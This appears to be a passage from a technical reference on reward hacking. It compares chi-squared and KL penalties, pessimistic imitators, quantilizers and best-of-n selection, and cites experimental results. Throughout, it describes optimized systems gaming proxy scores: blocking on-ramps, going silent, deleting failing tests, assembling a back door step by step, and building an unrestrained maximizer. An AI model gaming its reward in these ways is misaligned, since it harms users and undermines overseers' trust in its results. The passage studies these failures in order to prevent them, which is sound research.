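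These models therefore showed little sign of heavy tails, although no search can cover every possible text. Kwa and colleagues think true quality falls under heavy optimization more likely because error and quality depend on each other. They also warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since many quantities in the world are heavy-tailed.

A bounded score, such as the pass-or-fail reward in RLVR, removes this failure because its errors can't be heavy-tailed. An unchecked property can still be heavy-tailed. Artificially bounding a score can also hide differences that matter. If a trading program is scored on profits and losses clipped to a fixed range, it has no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one when both fall below that range.

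### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy is to measure distance with the *chi-squared divergence* (the average squared density ratio, minus 1), which is the $\chi^2$ in Liu and colleagues' guarantee. It grows with the density ratio, whereas KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. The three shifts in the table have chi-squared divergences of about $10^{10}$, $10^{12}$ and $10^{15}$, so the shifts that are smallest in nats are largest by this measure.

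Let $w$ be the density ratio and $Q$ any property with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the base model. Then

$$\mathbb E_\pi[Q]-\mu=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\bigl[(w-1)(Q-\mu)\bigr]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This needs only a finite variance. Raising the mean error by 1,500 in the example would take a chi-squared divergence of at least 3 million, however cleverly an optimizer spread the change. For best-of-16, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 from the KL formula, which assumes tails no heavier than normal.

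Chi-squared divergence also limits rare events more tightly than KL divergence does. Within a chi-squared divergence of 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most about one in a thousand, while within a KL divergence of 1 nat it can rise to almost one in ten.

Rényi divergences are a related family that includes $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how much the reward can be inflated, provided the tail shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. This condition covers many heavy tails but not the $t^{-3}$ tail in the example, where the finite-variance bound applies instead.

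Under a penalty of $\beta\chi^2/2$, the optimal density ratio rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, an output can become at most 11 times as likely as under the base model, compared with about 22,000 times under a KL penalty. The ratio can also reach zero, so the optimum may drop low-scoring outputs entirely, which never happens under a KL penalty.

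Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, combine the two penalties. They start from direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of the density ratio $z$, and their method replaces $\ln z$ with $z+\ln z$. They prove that its true reward falls short of any comparison model's by at most an amount proportional to

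$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of compared pairs and $\chi^2$ is the comparison model's divergence from the base model. The best-of-16 distribution has $1+\chi^2=8.3$ and best-of-100 has 50, so guaranteeing the same shortfall against best-of-100 takes about six times as many comparisons. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the most poorly covered model that training could produce, even if the comparison model is well covered.

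The proof assumes a standard model of how people choose between responses, and the constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The ideal $\beta$ also depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. The guarantee is weak for good behaviour that the base model almost never shows, because $\chi^2$ is then very large.

### What chi-squared penalties cost in experiments

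In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume, as Liu and colleagues later did, that the score and the true reward are correlated under the base policy. They derive a chi-squared penalty from this assumption and test it in five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, the score is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

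Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost the same as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Their penalty therefore compares how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

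The table gives true reward at the best penalty weight tested. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. The chatbot figures use scores from a stronger reward model in place of the true reward.

| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Watering robot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
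| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for pandemic policy. Most of its advantage on insulin came from comparing situations as well as actions, since a KL penalty that also compared both reached −48.9. For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty, though its results varied less between runs. Choosing the best penalty weight requires the true reward, so someone who can't measure that reward should expect worse results.

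### A planner that exploited accurate labels

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested both kinds of penalty on simulated robots. The planner starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations. At each step it generates 256 random variations of that policy's plan, scores them with a reward model learned from preferences and carries out the first action of their weighted average. Weights that rise exponentially with the score are optimal under a KL penalty, and weights that rise linearly are optimal under a chi-squared penalty. A *temperature* $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$, and a low temperature means hard optimization.

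| | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Exponential weights, low temperature | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Chi-squared weights, low temperature | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Chi-squared weights, calibrated temperature | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

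The figures are true returns, with successful runs in brackets. At a fixed low temperature, switching to chi-squared weights didn't help on these tasks. Bakshi and Bose found that the two kinds of weights gave similar true returns at the same distance from the original proposals, so chi-squared weights help mainly by staying closer to those proposals.

How far it is safe to move from the base model depends on the reward model's errors on the planner's own proposals. If those errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the true gain is at least the apparent gain minus $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the change-of-measure inequality. Bakshi and Bose prove that chi-squared weights give the best guarantee, at the temperature $\lambda$ where $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}=\sigma_e$. Once $\sigma_e$ is as large as the spread of the scores, no amount of optimization has a guaranteed gain.

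Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal $\sigma_e$. The reward model trained on human labels agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing, yet the planner using it never opened the drawer. One of the paper's authors had labeled the 300 pairs and had been unable to choose in 55 of them. Experiments with the true ranking suggest that the planner needed the order of those close pairs.

The calibrated version therefore estimates the errors from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. Its good results on the drawer with human labels came from not optimizing, and it gained less than other methods on a window-opening task where hard optimization worked well. The rankings came from the true return, which a robot in use would not have. When one author ranked the pairs for a reward model trained on that author's own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the rankings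 contained the same mistake as the reward model. Correcting for the many ties raised this to 10 of 10.

### An imperfect imitation as the base model

Developers usually want a model to stay close to how careful people behave, but the base model is only a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a model close to the imitation guarantees very little about whether it behaves like the people being imitated.

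Suppose a careful programmer never deletes a failing test, while the imitator does so once in a thousand attempts. The KL divergence of the programmer from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An optimized model that deletes failing tests as often as the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the programmer, because the programmer never deletes them.

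A good imitator leaves probability on such actions for a sensible reason, which is that it can't rule them out from a finite record. Cohen and colleagues develop this for an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. A program that is one bit longer starts with half the probability. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the human record so far.
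2. Add an instruction to behave the same way until some event that has never happened before, and to maximize reward after it.
3. The record can't distinguish the two programs, since the event has never occurred. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the altered program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's probability.
4. When the event happens, an optimized model can switch to maximizing reward at a total KL cost of at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats, however long it then runs.

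An instruction of 30 bits would thus add at most 21 nats to the KL divergence from the base model. More human data hardly helps, because it only slightly increases the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they also ran an experiment. A model based on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model. The teacher had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation (tokens are word fragments), and its architecture prevented it from exceeding that budget.

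With a limit of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment program scored each empty reply as a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the shift toward empty replies was less complete. In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and once the empty replies had begun, the base model itself predicted more of them. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat limit, empty replies took up a larger share, so protection depended on how close whole outputs were to the base model, and a low average divergence per token did not provide it.

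When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat model's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat model's 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model shows it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, and conclude that the base model overestimated how often this behaviour occurs. The experiment supports the claim that optimization amplifies a base model's simple behaviours. They acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the behaviour with the highest reward is generally simple.

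A chi-squared limit would penalize the switch to silence far more heavily, at about 22,000 instead of 10. But it would still measure distance from the imitator, so it would not correct the imitator's error in predicting what teachers do.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks a person for help with whatever probability is left over. With two plausible models of the programmer, it might look like this:

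| | Fix the code | Skip the test | Delete the test | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plausible model | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Second plausible model | 80% | 0% | 20% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A model's density ratios against the imitator are then at least as large as its ratios against the demonstrator, and so its KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator. So a model within 5 nats of the imitator is also within 5 nats of the demonstrator, and it can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. A larger set is more likely to include the true model, but it also leads to more requests for help.

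The known limit on these requests is that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. A probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ would satisfy this limit and produce about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. By then the agent would request help on only one step in 250, but the requests would never stop entirely. Someone therefore has to be available throughout, and the agent must be able to wait for help.

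Nobody has tested this imitator as a base for training a language model, because it cannot be computed exactly. Cohen and colleagues mention a group of separately trained models as a possible approximation, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might omit the model that matters. They also expect that staying close to human behaviour would limit how far a system could surpass people.

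### A base model that already has the fault

Staying close to a base model preserves its flaws, even when distance is measured perfectly. If 30% of the base model's passing patches have an injection vulnerability, ideal training on a pass-or-fail score with a KL or chi-squared penalty still leaves 30% of passing patches vulnerable.

Adding a reward for security later would help, but staying close to the base model would limit how much it could fix. A model kept within 0.1 nats of the base model must still write the security hole in at least 11% of those patches, and reducing that to 1% takes 0.31 nats. Staying close limits rare successes in the same way as rare disasters, so the stricter chi-squared measure gives more protection but allows less improvement.

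In the pandemic task, the base policy imitated real lockdown decisions and scored −12.26. The best of the six penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried reached −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. Staying close to the base policy prevented the disastrous results of unrestricted optimization but achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a weak reference policy differently. They train a policy on the faulty score without requiring it to stay close to the reference, then ask whether a run from the trained policy or one from the reference is better. They use the answers to learn a correction to the score, then retrain and repeat. The learning method discourages corrections where the score already ranked the two runs properly. Where the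 ranking was wrong, the method tends to lower the score of the worse run, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a score that is too high for some bad behaviour. In the traffic simulation, for example, the fault is the high score for blocking the on-ramps.

The repaired scores led to policies that beat the reference policy on all four tasks tested (traffic, pandemic, insulin and watering). They also beat the best distance penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialized policy, which would be useless to stay close to. The repaired score was still not safe to optimize indefinitely. On the insulin task, training on it for much longer eventually made results worse.

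A simulation generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random error, so every property that mattered could influence the answers. Human judges can correct only the faults they notice in the runs they see. They would not protect a property that nobody thinks to check, and without a distance penalty, nothing else would keep it from changing.

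## Choosing at random among good outputs

KL divergence is an average, so one rare kind of output can become common even when the divergence is small. Several simple selection rules instead limit the density ratio of every output. They work on a fixed base model without retraining it, and they don't require measuring how far the results have moved.

### Accepting the first valid output

The simplest method is to draw outputs from the base model one at a time and use the first one that passes the check. Korbak and colleagues described this filter. It makes every valid output $1/p$ times as likely as it was under the base model, where $p$ is the base model's pass rate. With a 20% pass rate, no fault can become more than five times as common as it was in the base model's outputs, even one that nobody has thought of.

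A fault becomes five times as common only if every faulty output passes. Suppose 20% of the base model's patches pass the tests and 1% contain an injection vulnerability. If every vulnerable patch passes, 5% of accepted patches will be vulnerable. If vulnerable patches pass at the same 20% rate as other patches, the share stays at 1%.

The rule selects only for validity, so the user gives up whatever they would have gained by picking the fastest or cheapest valid output. It also works poorly on hard tasks. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it needs 1,000 draws on average, and a fault can be 1,000 times as common among valid outputs as among all draws.

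An imperfect check makes unlimited drawing risky. Imagine a bug that the base model can't fix, although once in 10,000 attempts it writes a patch that fools the tests. Drawing until something passes will then return a bad patch every time. A cap on the number of draws mostly prevents this. With at most $n$ draws, an output that passes becomes

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

times as likely, which is never more than $n$. With a cap of 16, the search returns a bad patch at most 16 times in 10,000 and otherwise ends with no patch at all.

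### Quantilizers

Many tasks have a score that separates good valid outputs from mediocre ones. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a rule called the *quantilizer* for this case. MIRI's *New paper* explains that a quantilizer sorts the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

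In this reference's terms, sort all outputs by score and keep the highest-scoring ones that together have probability $q$ under the base model. The quantilizer then samples from the base model restricted to that group:

$$Q(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If one output straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts. With $q=1$ this is the base model. As $q$ shrinks, it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring output the base model can produce. Accepting the first valid output is the special case in which the score is pass or fail and $q$ is the pass rate.

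Now let $c(y)$ be any cost that the score leaves out. It must never be negative, but it can otherwise be anything. Since no output is more than $1/q$ times as likely as before,

$$\mathbb E_Q[c]=\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,c(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ therefore has at most 10 times the base model's expected cost, and one with $q=0.01$ has at most 100 times. This guarantee holds even with heavy tails, provided the base model's expected cost is finite.

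Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score among all rules that keep the expected cost within $1/q$ times the base level for every possible cost. One possible cost is 1 for a single output and 0 for the rest, so the rule can give that output at most $1/q$ times its base probability. The same limit applies to every output. The best strategy is therefore to raise the top-scoring output to its limit, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does. Someone who knows which outputs are costly can do better, because they don't need to guard against every possible cost.

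Choosing $q$ involves a trade-off. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the base model's hidden cost averages 0.01. All values are in standard deviations of the score.

| q | Average gain in score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
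| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The score grows slowly as $q$ shrinks, while the possible cost grows in proportion to $1/q$. The best value of $q$ here is about 0.026, but finding it requires knowing the base model's average hidden cost, which by assumption nobody has measured.

### Comparison with best-of-n and KL limits

Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee. The chance that a particular output appears among $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its base probability, and best-of-n can only return an output that was drawn. The chance of returning that output therefore has the same bound under any way of choosing from the draws, including the soft and pessimistic versions of best-of-n.

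Picking at random from the best $k$ of $n$ draws lowers the factor to $n/k$, because each draw has at most a $1/k$ chance of being picked. For example, picking at random from the best 10 of 1,000 draws makes no output more than 100 times as likely as in a single draw. This is also a practical way to approximate a quantilizer.

The next table compares two selection rules with a limit on KL divergence, for a normally distributed score. The last column shows how common an event with a base probability of one in a million can become.

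| Method | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any distribution within 4.6 nats | no limit | up to 4.6 | up to 3.03 | 38% |

At the same KL divergence, the quantilizer scores about 0.4 standard deviations below the highest possible average, but it rules out a disaster that the KL limit allows. Best-of-100 scores a little lower than the quantilizer because 37% of its outputs come from below the top 1%. No single distribution reaches both maxima in the last row. The one with the highest average score raises the top-scoring millionth of outputs to only about 4% of the total.

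The KL figure for best-of-n, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that the true divergence can be much smaller. If the base model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The paper also proves that the output chosen by best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the base model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. This limit is 94% for $n=16$, so a larger pool can add little by this measure.

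Random choice does little to limit ordinary drift. If readability has a correlation of −0.3 with the score and both are normally distributed, choosing at random from the top 1% lowers average readability by 0.80 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.75 for best-of-100. Choosing from the top 20% lowers it by 0.42. A large $q$ limits ordinary drift, and the randomness within the top group doesn't help.

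The guarantee is also relative to the base model's fault rate. If 1% of the base model's outputs are faulty, a factor of 100 allows every output to be faulty.

### Quantilizing human demonstrations

Random choice can also protect an agent whose reward signal is wrong in a few places. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that chooses at random among all states with an observed reward above some threshold. For instance, if 100 states appear to be worth at least 0.9 and one of them is really worth nothing, random choice still earns at least 0.89 on average, while an agent that always picks the state with the highest observed reward may earn zero. The paper notes that quantilizing can sacrifice a lot of observed reward, although the true reward may often be higher, and that in many environments an agent can't stay in one good state and has to spend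 much of its time travelling between good states.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method on three simulated tasks with recordings of human players. In each task, the score was a poor substitute for the true goal, and ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the difference.

| Task | Score | True goal | Result of reinforcement learning |
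|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | distance to the right | reach the finish quickly | the car stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | average forward lean | stay up and move forward | the robot leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | points in the game | points without trapping the ball | the ball bounced between two bumpers indefinitely |

Carey ranked the recorded runs by score, kept the top fraction $q$ and trained a small neural network to imitate them. On the true goal, these quantilizers beat reinforcement learning in all three tasks. Results were mixed against a fairer baseline, a network trained to imitate all the runs. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did much better than this baseline, while those with larger $q$ did about as well. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

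The pattern doesn't match the theory. Carey expected the best results in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the true goal can only be a loss, as Taylor's guarantee requires. A shortage of data may explain part of the mismatch, because only 380 pinball games were recorded and the top 1% is about four games. Carey also notes that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer and can fall short of its guarantee.

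The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used tiny networks, and most of the advantage over reinforcement learning came simply from imitating people.

### Soft best-of-n

More recent work still draws several outputs but relies less on the top score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies *soft best-of-n*, which draws $n$ outputs and picks output $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. With $\lambda=0$ the choice is uniform, which is equivalent to sampling once from the base model. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n.

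Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. The number of draws is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$, so it averages $\mu+1$. No output becomes more than $\mu+1$ times as likely as it was under the base model. When they first convert each score to its percentile among the base model's outputs, the resulting distribution is within 0.007 nats of the ideal distribution under a KL penalty with the same average score. Sampling can therefore imitate that penalty without any training.

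For scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, converting to percentiles also cuts the largest density ratio that a KL penalty allows from about 22,000 to 10, because no small group of outputs can then score far above all the others.

Khalaf and colleagues then state a theorem that, as $n$ grows, the average of any bounded true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.40 for a single draw, 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and 0.63 for best-of-1,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Reward hacking is usually pictured this way, with quality improving as the score rises until the highest scores, which come from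 exploiting the score's errors.

The tuning method HedgeTune uses a sample of outputs with known true rewards to find the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with scores altered so that, among the top 5%, the true reward fell as the score rose. With about 50 or more draws, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

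A more realistic test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, whose ratings counted as the truth. In some of the training data, 25% of the labels were wrong. Where best-of-$n$ first improved and then got worse as $n$ grew, tuning $\lambda$ kept the true rating at its peak. Where higher scores from the small model went with lower true ratings from the start, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, at which the scores have no effect.

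However, tuning needs true rewards for a sample of outputs, or a substitute such as a stronger and more expensive judge. If the judge doesn't measure a property either, that property has no influence on the tuning and is protected only by the general limit of a factor of $n$.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual candidates instead. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the base model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each response. The prediction tends to be poor for responses unlike those in training. To choose a response, they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each candidate's score and take the candidate with the highest result.

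They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on three sets of reasoning problems. The prediction network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The table shows the highest accuracy across all pool sizes and the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
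|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Low prediction error only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On the familiar problems, the combination did best and lost little accuracy as the pool grew. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it. The right weight for the penalty therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is on the task.

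In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The long answer did not give its final result in the required format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

The extra computation is modest, but building the prediction network takes some care. Larger networks predicted the representations better but were worse for selecting responses, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well. Replacing the reward model's representation with that of a random network removed most of the benefit. Giving the penalty 80% of the total weight reduced accuracy with 512 candidates from 81.0% to 74.9%.

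Yu and colleagues contrast their pessimistic method with an earlier one that keeps selection close to the base model in chi-squared divergence. The earlier method also stops accuracy from falling as the pool grows, but it seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. It discourages all unusual responses equally, including good ones. The pessimistic method, however, would not penalize an insecure patch that looks entirely ordinary.

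### Choosing a robot's next movement

Selection errors can cause physical harm when the outputs are movements. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm that handles objects near obstacles and human hands. A trained model proposes up to 75 short movements, a second simulation scores each for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one before choosing again. Khattar and colleagues put errors into the scoring simulation by either adding 10 centimetres of noise to the predicted positions of objects or making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

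Across all 60 test cases and the three kinds of error, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8% of episodes without selection and in 47.0% when selecting from 75 candidates. Violations of safety rules fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate scoring simulation, safe completion rose to 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%.

Some groups of tasks had clear failures that the average does not show. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, when the arm responded too strongly in the scoring simulation, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results, so we can't use them to estimate how often these failures happen.

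When object positions were noisy, filtering out candidates with predicted violations still let through unsafe movements in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more movements that are dangerous but look safe in the faulty simulation.

Soft best-of-n helped a little. The table compares always taking the best of 75 candidates with the soft setting that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each error.

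| Error in the scoring simulation | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a gap of four points is only about one and a half standard errors. No single setting was best for every error, and choosing almost uniformly at random lost most of the benefit of selection.

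Reweighting the two parts of the score was less dependable. It greatly improved results on the tasks with human hands, but when the arm responded too weakly, it lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. When object positions were noisy, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly.

### Compounding over repeated choices

A quantilizer's limit on each choice can become useless over a series of choices. If a coding agent makes six small changes to a program and picks each at random from the top-scoring 10% of the base model's options, each change is at most 10 times as likely as under the base model, but a particular sequence of six can be $10^6$ times as likely. Suppose a back door needs six specific changes, and the base model makes each of them a tenth of the time. The base model then builds the back door once in a million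 attempts on average, but the quantilizer builds it every time if those changes are also the top-scoring tenth at every step. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

The robot in Khattar and colleagues' tests can choose 40 times in an episode. With 75 candidates each time, a particular sequence of movements could become about $10^{75}$ times as likely, which is effectively no limit. Khattar and colleagues also found that more episodes contained at least two unsafe movements that the scoring simulation had rated as safe when the robot had more candidates to choose from.

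Compounding matters less if the hidden harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. The total harm is then the sum of the harm from each step, so if each step does at most 10 times its base level of harm, the total is also at most 10 times its base level. Wear on a robot's joints may add up in roughly this way. Harm from the back door doesn't, because any five of the six changes are harmless without the sixth.

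Applying the rule to whole sequences avoids the problem, but the agent must be able to predict and score everything before it acts. It would plan many complete sequences, score each one and pick at random from the best. Suppose the total score is the sum of 40 independent, normally distributed step scores, and no sequence may become more than 100 times as likely. Choosing from the top 1% of complete sequences raises the total by 2.67 standard deviations on average. Under the same limit, an agent choosing step by step can discard only the worst 11% of options at each step, which raises the total by 1.32 standard deviations.

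Risk also adds up over many separate uses. At $q=0.01$, a disaster that would otherwise happen once in a million uses can happen once in 10,000. A system that writes a million patches could then cause 100 disasters instead of one.

### Selection measured in bits

Naming one item in a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Choosing from the top 1/1,024 of a distribution is about equally selective, because an optimizer could go through a fixed list of random draws and send the number of the first one in that top group. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ therefore scores about as well as an optimizer limited to sending $\log_2(1/q)$ bits plus a constant. If the two did not differ in other ways, quantilizers would add nothing to the older idea of limiting a powerful system to very short messages, and such a system can do a lot of damage with ten well-chosen bits.

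But the equivalence applies to the score, not the hidden cost. An optimizer that may send any ten bits can choose a message that a person would send once in a billion times. A quantilizer based on human messages, with $q=1/1{,}024$, sends that message at most about once in a million times. The few-bit optimizer has the same protection only if it must choose from draws of the base distribution, which makes it best-of-n.

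A related worry is that an agent with a modest target might build a second system that maximizes without restraint, since that is an effective way to reach the target. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would build such a system once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does so at most once in 10,000. This answer weakens as delegating work to other AI systems becomes normal, because the base probability then rises.

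### When imitation or full optimization is better

Taylor's guarantee assumes that hidden effects are only ever losses. Carey worked out what happens without that assumption. Let the true value of an output be its score plus a hidden effect, and let the hidden effect average at least $-k$ under the base model. If no hidden effect is better than $+c$, the quantilizer's true value is on average at least

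$$\mathbb E_Q[\text{score}]-\frac kq-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

The last term appears because the quantilizer may discard the outputs with hidden benefits and keep those with hidden losses. Suppose half of the base model's outputs have a hidden effect of +1 and half have −1, so the average is zero. The top half by score could contain only the harmful outputs, and choosing from it would then give an average of −1. MIRI describes this as the case where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

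If hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilizing loses its advantage. Carey distinguishes two such cases:

- If no hidden loss can exceed a known size $c$, full optimization guarantees the highest score minus $c$, and imitation guarantees the average score minus $k$. Whichever of these is larger beats the guarantee of any quantilizer in between.
- If hidden losses have no limit either, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Any other rule makes some output more likely than before, and an enormous loss could sit on that output while benefits elsewhere keep the base model's average acceptable.

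These theorems compare worst cases, so a quantilizer without a guarantee can still do well, as it did in Hopper. Taylor's assumption probably fits a routine bug fix, because a patch seldom brings a huge benefit that nobody asked for but can easily delete data or open a security hole. The assumption fits a decision about which medicine to develop much less well, because some of the largest benefits may be ones that nobody thought to include in a score.

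## Matching typical human outputs

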